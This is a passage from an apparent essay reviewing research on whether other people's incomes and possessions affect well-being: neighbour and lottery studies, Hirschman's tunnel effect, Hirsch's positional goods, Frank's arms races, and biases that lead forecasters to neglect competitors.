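In all of these studies, incomes stayed the same and only information changed. Other researchers have looked at actual differences or rises in neighbours' incomes. The standard reference, Erzo Luttmer's *Neighbors as Negatives* (2005), matched a survey that interviewed some 10,000 Americans twice, in the late 1980s and early 1990s, to average earnings in their local area. Among people with the same income, those in higher-earning areas were less happy. A rise in neighbours' earnings went with about as large a drop in happiness as an equal fall in a person's own income, and the association was stronger for people who often socialised with their neighbours.

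Equal and opposite effects, taken at face value, would put a at about zero. But the areas had well over 100,000 inhabitants on average, so "neighbours" is a loose term, and people choose where to live. Perez-Truglia also points out that prices tend to be higher where incomes are higher, so a given salary buys less in a rich area. This could make residents less happy even if they never compare their pay with their neighbours'. Luttmer followed the same people over time, which accounts for lasting differences in temperament but not for differences in rents.

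Later studies of areas disagree even about the direction of the effect. Kudrna lists about as many findings that other people's income improves well-being as findings of no association, and more findings that it reduces well-being. In one British comparison she describes, higher income among people with similar characteristics was associated with lower life satisfaction when the researchers compared different people, but not when they followed the same people from year to year. As with the British results on income rank, the first method may have picked up lasting differences between people, or incomes in a reference group may change too little from year to year for the second method to detect an effect.

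*Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) offers a reason for the disagreement. Richer neighbours can affect a person in four ways: they pay for better public services, push up the cost of living, change what she expects to earn, and provoke envy or goodwill. In American data, the balance of these effects depended on distance. Higher incomes within a person's postal district were associated with greater well-being, and higher incomes in the wider metropolitan region with lower well-being. Good schools and safe parks mainly benefit people nearby, whereas rents rise across a whole city, so the pattern could arise without any comparison of incomes, though comparison may also contribute.

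Deaton and Stone's rejection of the relative-income account rests partly on evidence of this kind. Kudrna reports that in nearly all of their regional comparisons, people in richer areas had higher well-being. The equation predicts the same pattern if residents compare themselves only with one another, because their comparison terms cancel and only a affects the area's average. A positive slope across areas is therefore good evidence that a is above zero, which rules out the extreme version in which only standing counts. To learn about b, researchers have to compare that slope with the steeper one expected between richer and poorer people within an area.

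A lottery avoids the problem of people choosing their neighbours. Each week the Dutch Postcode Lottery draws a postal code and gives cash to everyone there who bought a ticket, and one of them also gets a new BMW. People in the same street who didn't take part get nothing. Kuhn, Kooreman and colleagues (2011) studied both groups and found that non-participants living next door to winners had significantly more, or more expensive, cars than other non-participants. Yet they were no less happy, which Card and colleagues cite as evidence against the comparison account.

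This null result comes from a randomised design, and it counts against any simple claim that a neighbour's good luck makes people miserable. But the winners weren't measurably happier either, so the prizes may have been too small, or the happiness question too insensitive, to show an effect. People may also judge a lottery win differently from a raise, since nobody loses face by not winning a lottery they never entered. The study does establish that neighbours can influence what people buy without changing how happy they say they are.

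In Kenya the sums were much larger relative to income. The charity GiveDirectly has given cash to poor rural households there in several randomised trials, and Johannes Haushofer, James Reisinger and Jeremy Shapiro analysed an early one in *Is Your Gain My Pain?* People's life satisfaction fell where their neighbours had received more money, most of all among those who had received nothing themselves. But their happiness, stress and symptoms of depression didn't change, and the fall in life satisfaction faded with time. People are more likely to compare themselves with others when rating their lives than during an ordinary afternoon, so if comparison was the cause, one would expect roughly this result, with lower ratings but no change in mood.

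A later trial was big enough to change the local economy. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) reports on one-off payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 households across 653 villages. In the villages drawn for the programme, every household poor enough to pass a basic means test received the money (Haushofer, Miguel and colleagues, 2018, *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers in Kenya*). The payments came to over 15% of the area's annual output. Recipients spent much of the money nearby, and each dollar transferred raised local economic activity by about $2.50. Households that received no transfer also ended up materially better off, and prices barely rose.

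Households left out of the scheme therefore received some money from other people's gains but also lost standing. By the equation, such a household comes out ahead if its own gain multiplied by a + b is larger than the village's average gain multiplied by b. A reviewer who considered only envy would overlook the household's own gain. The Dutch lottery is a purer test of comparison because its prizes were too small to enrich the rest of the street, but the Kenyan programme looks much more like an actual policy.

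### The tunnel effect

Other people's success can also give us hope. In *The Changing Tolerance for Income Inequality in the Course of Economic Development* (1973, with a mathematical appendix by Michael Rothschild), the economist Albert Hirschman asks the reader to imagine a traffic jam in a tunnel with two lanes going the same way. After a long wait, one lane starts to move. A driver in the stationary lane cheers up, because he assumes the jam has cleared ahead and his turn will come soon. If the other lane keeps moving and his doesn't, he begins to suspect foul play and may be ready to cross the line into the other lane.

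Hirschman used this to explain why people in fast-growing poor countries often put up with rising inequality for years and then quite suddenly stop. For a time, people see each new fortune as a sign of what may be possible for everyone. In the equation, another person's gain is then worth −b plus the value of the hope it gives, and the total can be positive. Hirschman thought this hope depended on people identifying with those who were getting ahead. If the winners all belong to another ethnic group or region, people who haven't gained have little reason to think they soon will.

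Card and colleagues tested whether employees treat colleagues' salaries as a sign of what they can hope to earn or simply compare them with their own pay. If the salaries are a sign of future earnings, a low-paid lecturer who looks up her department should be pleased, and the best-paid professor should be disappointed to see no higher salary to aim for. Instead, the low-paid were less satisfied and the high-paid didn't react. In an established institution with known pay scales, a colleague's higher salary apparently does little to raise employees' hopes for their own pay.

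Senik found the opposite in post-Soviet Russia. In *When Information Dominates Comparison* (2004), she estimated what people with a given education, occupation and region typically earned. Among Russians with the same income, those whose peers earned more were more satisfied. In the chaos of the 1990s, the earnings of similar people were probably the best clue to one's own future. Her later comparison of several countries, *Ambition and Jealousy* (2008), found the same hopeful pattern in post-communist Europe and the United States, but envy in Western Europe, where she considered people's positions more fixed.

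Age seems to matter in a similar way. Kudrna cites a study by FitzRoy and colleagues (2011) in which other people's higher incomes were associated with greater well-being for people under 46 and lower well-being for people over 46. A 25-year-old engineer can expect to earn what senior engineers earn now, whereas a 60-year-old who never became one sees what he missed. But differences between generations could produce the same pattern, and none of these comparisons between countries or age groups is an experiment. The evidence fits Hirschman's conditions reasonably well but doesn't show that hope causes the difference.

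Information that makes people less satisfied at first can also benefit them later. In the Finnish experiment, people who learned that they ranked lower in their occupation than they had thought became less satisfied with their incomes, but according to the tax register they went on to earn more that year. Presumably some of them asked for a raise or moved. Surveys that measure satisfaction minutes or days after the news would record the drop in satisfaction but miss the later rise in earnings.

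Hirschman's story is most relevant to plans that reach people in stages. Those still waiting may be glad to see others go first, especially if they know the date of their own turn. Their reaction during a trial in one region could make the plan look better than it is, or far worse if they doubt that their turn will come. Once everyone has the benefit, people no longer feel the hope of getting it or the loss of standing from going without.

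### When the reference group itself changes

None of the studies above observed a gain that everyone shared. In some, only some people got richer, and in others, incomes stayed the same but people's information changed. Both kinds of study can show whether other people's incomes matter and roughly how large b is. Using them to estimate the value of a shared gain requires assuming that a stays the same and that people keep comparing themselves with the same group in the same way after the society around them has changed.

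Unemployment comes closest to a change that many people share, although it is a loss. Kudrna reports that people tend to be less satisfied when national unemployment is high, but that being out of work generally hurts the individual less at such times. Losing a job carries less shame when many neighbours have lost theirs too. But a few studies have found no link between local or national unemployment and well-being, or even a positive one. Mass unemployment also leaves most people in work, so it doesn't show what happens when a change reaches everyone.

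A large social change could easily alter whom people compare themselves with. The Norwegian websites did so without changing what an income could buy, so a should have stayed the same while b grew. Suppose a and b were both 0.20 on the ladder, and greater visibility then raised their sum by 29%, as it did for happiness in Norway. A private gain would then be worth 0.516 per log unit, and a shared gain still 0.20. Someone who judged a shared gain by imagining a private one would have overstated it by a factor of 2 before the change and about 2.6 after. A plan that brings people online, or publishes what they earn, could therefore make an imagined private gain a worse guide to the value of a shared one.

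People's reference groups can also change when societies merge. When Germany reunified in 1990, East Germans became citizens of a country in which most people were a good deal richer than they were. In an invented example, an Eastern worker's income rises by 40%, along with everyone else's in the East, and Western incomes are still twice as high afterwards. He used to compare himself only with other Easterners, but now half of his comparison is with the West. With a and b both at 0.20, the extra income adds about 0.07 points to his ladder score, and the new comparison subtracts about the same amount. He therefore feels no better despite being much richer, even though nobody near him has moved ahead of him.

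In *Money Does Matter!* (2004), Paul Frijters, John Haisken-DeNew and Michael Shields followed East Germans through the decade after reunification. Life satisfaction rose along with real incomes, and they attributed more than a third of the rise to income growth. So comparison with the West, however common, didn't cancel the benefit of catching up. But East Germans also gained political freedom and the right to travel, and many lost jobs they had expected to keep for life. Most had also been watching Western television for years, so the West was not an entirely new standard of comparison. Reunification shows that a poorer society can join a richer one and become more satisfied, but not how much more satisfied East Germans would have been with the same incomes and no richer West to compare themselves with.

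People may also compare the present with their own past. To the extent that they do, a shared gain is at first worth nearly as much to them as a private one, because a general doubling of incomes leaves everybody better off than they were last year. Older East Germans could remember waiting years for a car, but their grandchildren, who never had to, are more likely to compare their cars with their neighbors' cars.

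## Which goods lose value when everyone has them

The comparison equation treats income as one thing, but some of the goods people buy with it lose much more value than others when everyone has them. If everybody in a town gets a better car, each driver still has better brakes and a working heater, but there is also more traffic, and the new cars no longer attract attention. The value of a general rise in income therefore depends partly on what people want to buy with it, and on whether there can be enough of those goods for everyone.

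### Hirsch's argument

The economist Fred Hirsch wrote *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) about goods that growth can't make plentiful. He never defined his terms exactly, but *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) reconstructs them from how he used them. Hirsch's "material economy" produces things like food and phones, which workers can make in ever larger numbers per hour without lowering their quality. In his "positional economy", supply can grow little or not at all, at least for some years, unless quality falls. His examples include paintings by old masters, suburban land, unspoilt tourist destinations and leadership jobs.

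Suppose a lake has room for 100 houses and 1,000 families want one. The 100 families who can pay most live there. If every family's income doubles, they can all bid about twice as much, the price of a house roughly doubles, and the same 100 families still live there. Access depends on how a family's income ranks against the others', which is presumably why Hirsch called such goods positional.

Some scarce goods do not go to the highest bidder. When nobody restricts access to a good, crowds can spoil it. Families move to a suburb to be near open country, then another suburb goes up beyond it and cuts them off. Each family chose sensibly given what it could see at the time. With leadership jobs, employers make the selection harder. As more people get degrees, applicants have to study for more years than their parents did to get the same posts.

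Hirsch used this to explain why growth kept disappointing people who had become much richer. Once most families have enough food, clothing and shelter, they start to want what richer people already enjoy, and growth can't supply much of that. His argument is weaker where people will accept a substitute. If there is another lake an hour away, the 100 houses matter less. Supply can also be less fixed than it looks, since a government can build a second road or let farmland return to nature. Tyssedal points out that competition for nearly fixed goods is therefore not strictly zero-sum, although Hirsch described it that way.

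### Why some goods can't spread

Frank counts a good as positional if its value depends heavily on comparison. Hirsch's class of goods is different, and Tyssedal suggests the plainer name "fixed-supply goods" for it. The two classes overlap, but distinguishing them helps to predict what would happen if a plan tried to give everybody more of a good.

Access to the seashore is in fixed supply. People want it for the sea and the sand, and would want it just as much if they didn't know who else had it. A shared rise in income can therefore push up the price of a beach house even if nobody cares about status.

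People enjoy some goods partly because few others have them. A numbered print loses some of its appeal once anyone can own one, as does a club with a waiting list once anyone can join, even if the print and the club are otherwise unchanged. A machine that made perfect copies for free would end a shortage of beach umbrellas, but it would also end the rarity that people valued in the numbered print.

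A good can also be useful mainly for winning a contest. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift were describing such goods in 2006 when they defined positional goods as those whose value to the owner depends on the owner's place in the distribution. Their examples included education and legal representation. Tyssedal imagines ten candidates for three attractive jobs, which go to the three with the most education. If all ten study for another four years, the same three people will very likely get the jobs. Giving every candidate another degree would therefore help nobody get an attractive job, whereas adding three such jobs would help three people.

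Brighouse and Swift also argue that reducing the education of those who have the most would benefit everyone below them. Tyssedal uses the same example to reject this, because the top three candidates still get the jobs when the gaps between candidates shrink. He's right about contests that the highest-ranked always win. But a better lawyer only improves the odds of winning a lawsuit, so the weaker side gains if the stronger side loses its best lawyer.

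Many goods fit more than one of these descriptions. The flat near the good school stands on scarce land, may impress visitors, and helps a child compete for a university place. Comparison can also lower a good's value when no contest or status is involved. Tyssedal mentions headphones that sound worse to their owner once he has tried a newer pair, whether or not anybody else knows which pair he uses.

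### An arms race over a job

Frank uses the term "positional externality" for the harm that one person's spending does to other people's relative position. An externality is a harm that falls on someone other than the person who decides, as with smoke from a factory. In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, Frank (2005) compares the result to an arms race, in which two countries spend more and more on weapons and neither becomes safer.

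In a hypothetical case, Anna and Ben want the same job, worth 10 points to whoever gets it. The employer picks the applicant with more education and tosses a coin if they have the same amount. Another year of study subtracts 3 points for fees and lost free time, and teaches nothing the job requires. The table shows how many points each can expect on average.

| | Ben stops studying | Ben studies another year |
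|---|---|---|
| Anna stops studying | Anna 5, Ben 5 | Anna 0, Ben 7 |
| Anna studies another year | Anna 7, Ben 0 | Anna 2, Ben 2 |

Whatever Ben does, Anna does better by studying. She gets 7 points instead of 5 if he stops, and 2 instead of 0 if he carries on. Ben is in the same position, so they both study and get 2 points each instead of 5. If someone asked Anna to imagine having the extra year while Ben's situation stayed the same, she would correctly expect to gain 2 points, but a scheme that gave the year to both of them would leave her 3 points worse off. In the comparison equation, a shared gain is only worth less than a private one when *a* is above zero, but in a contest like this it can leave both people worse off than before.

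The conclusion depends on how much they learn during the year. If each of them gains skills worth 2 points, studying leaves them with 4 points each, still less than the 5 they would have had without it. If the skills are worth more than 3 points, both are better off for having studied, and there is no trap. Reviewers who see an arms race in every expansion of education are therefore assuming that what people learn is worth less than what they give up to study.

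According to Frank, an arms race requires relative position to matter more in one area than in another. A country that falls behind in weapons may lose its independence, while one that falls behind in living standards only feels poorer, so rival countries spend too much on weapons. If falling behind hurt equally in both areas, each country would lose as much by neglecting living standards as it gained by arming. Frank thinks households similarly spend too much on houses and take too little free time, because having a smaller house than others puts a family at a greater disadvantage than having a shorter holiday.

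He puts this down less to envy than to real rewards for outspending others, such as a place at a good school. But the housing race is less wasteful than Anna and Ben's, because the money that families bid for a flat goes to whoever sells it. The families' loss is the free time they gave up to earn that money, and this is partly offset by what their extra work produced for other people.

Frank also argues that spending by the richest sets off a cascade. When they build larger houses, people slightly below them begin to find their own houses small, and so on down the scale. The median new American house grew by roughly a third, from under 1,600 square feet in 1980 to over 2,100 in 2001, while the median earner's income had risen only about 15% since 1979. The figures fit his account, but people who buy new houses are richer than average, so their incomes probably grew by more than 15%.

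*The Mcmansion Effect* offers better evidence, from surveys of house satisfaction matched to the locations of three million American suburban houses. Homeowners were less satisfied with their own houses when very large houses were built in their county. They weren't less satisfied with their neighbourhoods, so a general dislike of the new buildings is unlikely to explain the result. The effect also depended on how close the large houses stood to roads, where people would see them. These findings are good evidence for social comparison, although satisfaction with one's house is narrower than satisfaction with one's life.

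### Choosing between imaginary worlds

Researchers usually identify the most positional goods by asking people to choose between two imaginary worlds. In one of Frank's examples, people choose between a 4,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 6,000 square feet and a 3,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 2,000. He reports that most pick the smaller house. In the other, they choose between four weeks' vacation where others have six and two weeks where others have one. Most pick the four weeks, and Frank concludes that housing is positional and vacation time isn't.

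But the larger house is only a third bigger than the smaller one, while the longer vacation is twice as long as the shorter one. If square feet or weeks replace income in the comparison equation, a person picks the smaller house when b is more than about 0.35 times a, and the longer vacation when b is less than about 0.63 times a. Someone whose b is half of a for both goods would therefore make the majority's choice in both cases. These answers alone don't show that Frank is right about housing, though he may be.

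*Is More Always Better?* (1998), by Sara Solnick and David Hemenway, surveyed staff and students at the Harvard School of Public Health. Respondents could earn $50,000 where others earned $25,000, or $100,000 where others earned $200,000, with the same prices in both cases. About half chose the $50,000. A vacation question with the same ratios offered two weeks where others had one, or four weeks where others had eight, and only about a fifth chose the two weeks. Relative position mattered most for physical attractiveness and praise from a supervisor.

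In each question, the world where the respondent has higher standing offers half as much of the good as the other world, and the equation gives it the higher value when b is greater than a/2. An even split on income would put the typical respondent at about b = a/2, which makes a shared gain worth two-thirds of a private one. For vacation, b would be below a/2 for roughly four in five respondents. This is a rough calculation on a small and unusual group, but it suggests a real difference between money and free time.

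The economist Robin Hanson collected results from several of these surveys in *Mea Culpa*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. In a second survey by Solnick and Hemenway, from 2005, health and safety were among the least positional items. People also cared more about their relative position for good things, such as restaurant meals, than for bad things, such as painful dental work, presumably because other people's pain is little comfort to someone in pain.

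Respondents face no consequences for any of these answers. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that the answers depend on how researchers set up the questions and on how much respondents know, and that people's actual choices show an interest in real income. Migration seems to support this, since millions of people have left a decent position in a poor country for a job near the bottom of a rich one. But many migrants still compare themselves with people back home, and by that comparison they have gained standing as well as money.

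A respondent might choose the $50,000 for practical reasons rather than out of vanity. The questionnaire held prices constant, but she could reasonably suspect that if she took the $100,000, neighbours earning twice as much would still get the best flats. These choices are also affective forecasts. They show which world people think would suit them better, and people may be wrong about that in either direction.

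### Jewellery and warm rooms

In *Wealth, Warmth, and Well-Being*, Hsee, Yang and colleagues (2009) asked how happy people were with things they already had. They distinguished between the experiences of having money, acquiring a good and consuming it. For example, someone might receive a bonus, buy a coat with it and then wear the coat in winter. Few people can tell whether the bonus is good without comparing it to another amount, but they can feel whether the coat keeps them warm.

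Hsee and colleagues concluded from a laboratory experiment and a survey that happiness with money and with acquiring goods is relative. Happiness with consuming goods can be relative or absolute, depending on whether people can judge the good by experience alone. The survey asked residents of 31 Chinese cities about their homes' winter temperature and the value of their jewellery, and Chicago Booth's *Looking for a Deal on Happiness?* gives some of the figures.

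Within each city, people with warmer rooms were happier with the temperature, and people with more valuable jewellery were happier with their jewellery. As with incomes, if people compare themselves mainly with others in their own city, differences within a city reflect a + b, while differences between cities reflect only a.

Across all 31 cities, people were happier with the temperature of their homes where homes were warmer, but happiness with jewellery was flat or slightly lower where jewellery was worth more. Homes averaged 18.6°C in Beijing and 15°C in Nanjing, and average happiness with the temperature was 5.18 and 4.6. Jewellery was worth an average of 9,700 yuan in Shanghai and 4,300 yuan in Wuhan, yet average happiness with it was nearly the same, at 4.74 and 4.65.

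On this evidence, a is clearly above zero for warmth and close to zero for the value of jewellery. People in different cities may use the rating scale differently, and a city with warm homes may also have better housing overall. But neither problem explains why the results for warmth and jewellery differ so much. A more important limit is that respondents rated their satisfaction with one good at a time, so the ratings don't measure how much each good adds to their lives.

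Beyond some point, more warmth also stops making people better off. The city averages ranged from about 14°C to 20°C, and nobody wants a living room at 35°C. Hirsch worried about what people would want once they had enough of goods like warmth.

### Does standing matter more in rich countries?

In *On relative income and life satisfaction*, Graafland (2025) used surveys from 101 countries and found that relative income had less effect on life satisfaction in rich countries than in poor ones, while absolute income had more. The result held with other measures of relative income and when Graafland split the countries into four income groups. If Hirsch was right, relative income should instead matter more to people's satisfaction as countries grow richer and basic needs are met.

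One reason may be that people in poor countries compete for necessities. Frank observes that even in the worst famines there was always some food, and it went to those who had more than their neighbours. He uses this to explain why natural selection would have made people care about rank, but it also suggests that rank could matter most where necessities are scarcest. Someone who falls to the bottom in a rich country with public hospitals has less to fear.

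Graafland also found that relative income had a weaker effect in individualistic countries and in countries where people trust one another, and a stronger effect in unequal countries. The result for trust resembles the one for civic engagement in the worldwide study of income rank. It makes the comparison harder to interpret, because a country doesn't necessarily become more trusting by becoming richer. Barrington-Leigh had found in Gallup data that rank's advantage over income as a predictor was largest in richer countries, which suggests the opposite.

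Hirsch's prediction therefore has little support as a general law, but his point about lakes and leadership jobs doesn't depend on it. House prices near good schools can rise with incomes even if people in rich countries are less affected by their relative position. The evidence also doesn't cover countries several times richer than today's richest, since no one has observed one.

### Many ladders instead of one

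In *Polycentric status contests* (2026), the political economist Vlad Tarko argues that markets tend to reduce the harm from competition for position, even though this competition becomes more prominent as societies grow richer. When a status good becomes expensive, other people have a reason to supply alternatives. In his model, this tends to break up the worst kinds of positional goods into competing hierarchies, eliminate some altogether, and turn the most damaging status competitions into more beneficial competitions for prestige. He thinks governments often do the reverse by propping up a single hierarchy.

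The idea is older than Tarko's model. In *Class, Flatus, Parties*, Farrell (2006) disputes the writer Will Wilkinson's claim that people could avoid positional conflict if the dimensions of status kept multiplying. Only a tenth of people can be in the top tenth of anything, but different people can be in the top tenth at chess, gardening and marathon running. If there were ten such hierarchies, everyone took part in all of them, and success in each was independent of success in the others, about 65% of people would be in the top tenth of at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

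People would also have to care most about the rankings in which they do well. Frank describes something like this in the labour market. Workers who like being near the top can accept lower pay to join a firm where they outrank their colleagues. Others take more money to be the least productive person in a better firm. This sorting lets people choose how much rank they want, although each firm still has workers at the bottom.

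Adding more status hierarchies helps less because they aren't independent of one another. Money helps people rise in most of the others, including marathon running if it buys time to train, but a chess trophy can't be used to pay rent. More hierarchies could make it easier to feel respected in a very rich society, but they wouldn't create more houses by the lake or more places at the good school.

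### If AI makes most products cheap

Economists have begun to apply these ideas to an economy in which AI can make most products very cheaply. In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas (2026) expects people to shift their spending towards exclusive goods and towards goods and services that they value partly for who provides them. He calls this the relational sector and includes teachers, nurses, therapists and tailors as well as artists.

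Imas starts with farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. Food became cheap, incomes rose, and people spent the difference on other things without eating less. He cites research by Diego Comin and colleagues that attributes over 75% of such shifts between sectors to rising income rather than changing prices. Rich households already spend a larger share of their budgets on human services. The top fifth of American households spend about 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth in total, but the ratio is much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

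In an experiment by Imas and Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for the same product after learning that a random group of others wouldn't be able to get it. The buyers were anonymous, so they couldn't be hoping to impress anyone, and because the exclusion was random, it gave them no hint about quality. Imas concludes that people simply like having what others want and can't have. If so, they would be willing to pay only about half as much if everyone could have the product.

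Imas and Graelin Mandel had people bid for art prints. People bid 44% more for a human-made print when it was the only copy than when it was one of many, but only 21% more for an AI-made print. Imas thinks people see anything AI helped make as reproducible, regardless of how many copies they are told exist. Most of the prints' value didn't depend on exclusivity. By these figures, a widely copied human-made print would keep about 69% of the price of a unique one (1 ÷ 1.44), and an AI-made print about 83%. But a bid measures what people will pay before they own something, and their pleasure in it may fade at a different rate.

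Imas's relational sector includes goods that respond differently when everyone gains. A good nurse is worth no less to a patient when other patients have good nurses too. Time limits nursing, because people can't, on average, receive more hours of individual human attention than they give. The economist Roy Harrod argued similarly in 1958 that most people could never have mansions that need a large staff. Cheap AI-made products could free many people to become nurses and teachers, but they couldn't give every household three full-time human servants.

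In a comment under the essay, the economist Philip Trammell objects that Imas leaves out new products. Since the Dark Ages, the rich seem to have spent more than the poor on artisanal goods, and people are now hundreds of times richer than they were. Yet almost none of today's spending goes to human performers, presumably because people have invented so many other things to buy. AI would speed up the invention of new products as well as making existing ones cheap. But Imas predicts only that human services will remain a substantial part of rich economies, not that workers' share of total income will hold up.

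The value of a shared gain depends a good deal on who is right. If demand moves to exclusive goods, as Imas expects, much of the extra income will go into bidding for things only some people can have. A general rise in income will keep buying real improvements if, as Trammell expects, new products that everyone can enjoy keep arriving. A long stretch of history supports Trammell, but Imas can reply that cheap goods have never before met so many people's basic needs.

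### Goods ranked by how well they survive sharing

The studies used different measures, including ratings, bids and hypothetical choices, so the order of neighbouring rows in this table is partly a matter of judgement.

| Good | Value that survives when everyone has more | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Warm rooms in winter | Nearly all, up to a comfortable temperature | Data: Hsee and colleagues |
| Clean drinking water | Nearly all | Reasoning only |
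| Health and safety | Most | Data, but only hypothetical choices: Solnick and Hemenway's 2005 survey |
| Vacation time | Most | Data, but only hypothetical choices: Solnick and Hemenway's 1998 survey |
| A nurse's or teacher's attention | Most, but total hours are limited | Reasoning only |
| AI-made art print | About 83% of the price | Data: bids reported by Imas |
| Human-made art print | About 69% of the price | Data: bids reported by Imas |
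| Income in general | Perhaps two-thirds, with wide uncertainty | Data, but only hypothetical choices: Solnick and Hemenway's 1998 survey |
| A larger house | The space survives, some of the satisfaction doesn't | Data on the direction, not the amount: *The Mcmansion Effect* |
| A higher degree | The learning survives, the advantage over other applicants doesn't | Reasoning only |
| More valuable jewellery | Almost none of the extra value | Data: Hsee and colleagues |
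| An "undiscovered" beach | Little, once the crowds arrive | Reasoning only |
| A place in the top tenth | None | Arithmetic |

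## Why forecasters overlook other people's change

A grade in a course marked on a curve is a purely positional good. If the top 15% of the class get an A, then 15% get an A however easy the exam is. A change that affects every student can help some and hurt others, but it can't change their average chance of an A. Such courses are therefore convenient for testing whether people allow for changes in other people's circumstances, because researchers know the right answer for the group without measuring anyone's happiness.

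Windschitl, Kruger and Simms (2003), in *The Influence of Egocentrism and Focalism on People's Optimism in Competitions*, asked 46 students at the University of Illinois to imagine taking a course in which they had scored in the middle of the class so far and had only the final exam left. One group read nothing more. Another group read that the professor had fallen behind and would have to use the two planned review sessions for new material. A third read that the professor had dropped the last unit, so the class could spend both sessions reviewing. The students then predicted what percentage of the class they would finish ahead of. The average prediction was 60.6% after the shared hardship, 68.3% with no news and 71.3% after the shared benefit.

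All three figures are high for a supposedly average person, which is ordinary overconfidence. The differences between them illustrate the shared-circumstance effect, in which people tend to expect a benefit or hardship that all competitors share to change their own chances of winning. Because there were so few students, only the difference between the hardship and the benefit was statistically reliable for predicted rank.

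Windschitl and colleagues got clearer results from a second experiment, in which they asked 89 students how various events would affect their chances of finishing in the top half of a class. If the instructor gave everyone an exam meant for graduate students, 70 thought their chances would fall, 17 expected no effect and only 2 thought their chances would improve. Some of the 70 could have been right, since a hard exam may favour the best students. But one student's chances can fall only if another's rise, and very few students expected theirs to rise.

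Making it obvious that the change affected everyone helped only partly. When the instructor added 10 points to everyone's final score, 42 students saw that this wouldn't affect their chances, but 45 thought it would help them, even though adding the same number to every score doesn't change the order. Of the 42 who were right, 29 still thought the graduate exam would hurt their chances.

### Egocentrism and focalism

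Windschitl and colleagues proposed two main causes, egocentrism and focalism. Egocentrism here means that people give more weight to what they know about themselves than to what they know about others, because knowledge about themselves comes to mind more easily and they are surer of it. Focalism is the tendency to concentrate on whichever outcome a question mentions. Someone who is asked "Will you win?" thinks about herself partly because the question is about her.

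To separate the two causes, the researchers needed to ask about somebody else. They used a trivia game in which pairs of students met, talked for five minutes and then estimated their chances of beating each other in 30 categories. Half the categories were easy, such as fast food chains, and half were hard, such as Baroque music. In the first version of the game, students who answered in percentages gave themselves an average chance of 63% in the easy categories and 19% in the hard ones. Exactly one player would win each category, so both averages should have been 50%. All 50 students were more optimistic about the easy categories than the hard ones.

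Experiment 4 repeated the game with 160 students, but half of them estimated their rival's chances instead of their own.

| Question | Easy categories | Hard categories | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely are you to win? | 55.0% | 24.8% | +30.2 points |
| How likely is your rival to win? | 47.9% | 57.0% | −9.1 points |

Focalism alone would have led students asked about their rival to think mainly about what the rival knew, and to give the rival better odds in the easy categories. If only egocentrism were involved, they would have thought about their own knowledge whichever question they answered, and the second difference would have been about −30. The actual difference was negative but much smaller in size, so egocentrism apparently made students judge even their rival's chances by their own knowledge, while focalism partly offset this by drawing attention to the rival.

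The students also rated their own and their rivals' knowledge of each category on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave themselves 4.9 for the easy categories and 2.1 for the hard ones, and gave their rivals 5.0 and 2.5. So they realised that the hard categories would be hard for their rivals too, but made little use of this when estimating their own chances. Similarly, the woman with the doubled income may know that everyone else's income has also doubled, but give this little weight when she imagines her new life.

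When there are many competitors, people may also overlook how a change affects others because they find it harder to imagine its effect on a crowd than on one person. The trivia game had only one rival, so the effect doesn't depend on this difficulty, but Windschitl and colleagues think the difficulty adds to the effect in larger competitions. It may also affect reviewers of a national plan, who have to imagine a change in the lives of millions of people.

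The bias also appeared when people placed bets. In small groups, 97 students played poker with and without wild cards, which can stand for any card the holder chooses. They bet between 23% and 29% more chips when wild cards were in play. They bet more even before anyone had looked at their cards, when every player was equally likely to have a wild card. Wild cards may also have made the game more exciting, which could have led players to bet more without expecting to win more. The bets are therefore weaker evidence than the exam answers, but they suggest that the bias isn't limited to questionnaires.

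### When it makes sense to think mostly about oneself

Kruger, Windschitl and colleagues argue in *The rational side of egocentrism in social comparisons* (2008) that part of the bias is reasonable. Suppose a student is about to play a stranger at trivia about ancient Mesopotamia. She is certain that she knows almost nothing about it, but can only guess what the stranger knows. It makes sense for her to give more weight to her own ignorance and conclude that she will probably lose. The stranger can sensibly reach the same conclusion, even though they can't both lose.

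If missing information is the cause, people should show less bias when they know more about others. Kruger and colleagues asked 35 students at New York University how often they did 40 things compared with the typical student, on a scale from −4 to +4. The students rated themselves 1.23 points above the typical student for common private activities, such as thinking about a loved one, but only 0.65 above for common activities that others can easily see, such as wearing jeans. For rare activities, they rated themselves 0.91 below the typical student, whether the activity was private or public. In this study, then, better information reduced the bias only for common activities. Across three studies, Kruger and colleagues found that knowing more about others reduced the bias but did not remove it.

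Familiarity with the rival had a larger effect in Windschitl and colleagues' trivia game. The gap between easy and hard categories was about 32 points for students who imagined playing a stranger and 11 for those who imagined playing a close friend. People may therefore make smaller errors about a raise shared with colleagues, whom they know and often compare themselves with, than about one shared with the whole country.

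Missing information can't explain all of the errors, though. Windschitl and colleagues point out that students who thought that 10 extra points for everyone would help them didn't have to guess what their classmates would receive. Similarly, a person who hears that every income will double knows that her neighbours' incomes will too, although she has to guess what they will do with the money.

### Businesses and voters

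People also neglect their competitors when their own money is at stake. In Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo's *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), players decided whether to enter a market in which only the highest-ranked entrants made money. More players entered when skill determined the ranking than when chance did. This increase was larger among people who had volunteered knowing that skill would matter. According to Collins's *Overconfidence*, these volunteers seem to have overlooked that the others had also volunteered because they thought they were good. Camerer and Lovallo called this reference-group neglect.

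Danková and Servátka (2019) point out in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry* that most of the original sessions consisted entirely of men. General overconfidence could also explain why more people enter when skill counts. A later experiment by Don Moore and colleagues (2007), which Collins describes, is closer to the trivia game. Too many people entered industries that looked easy to compete in, and too few entered those that looked hard. Overconfidence alone would predict too many entrants in both. The difference makes more sense if people acted as though the ease or difficulty of the business affected only them.

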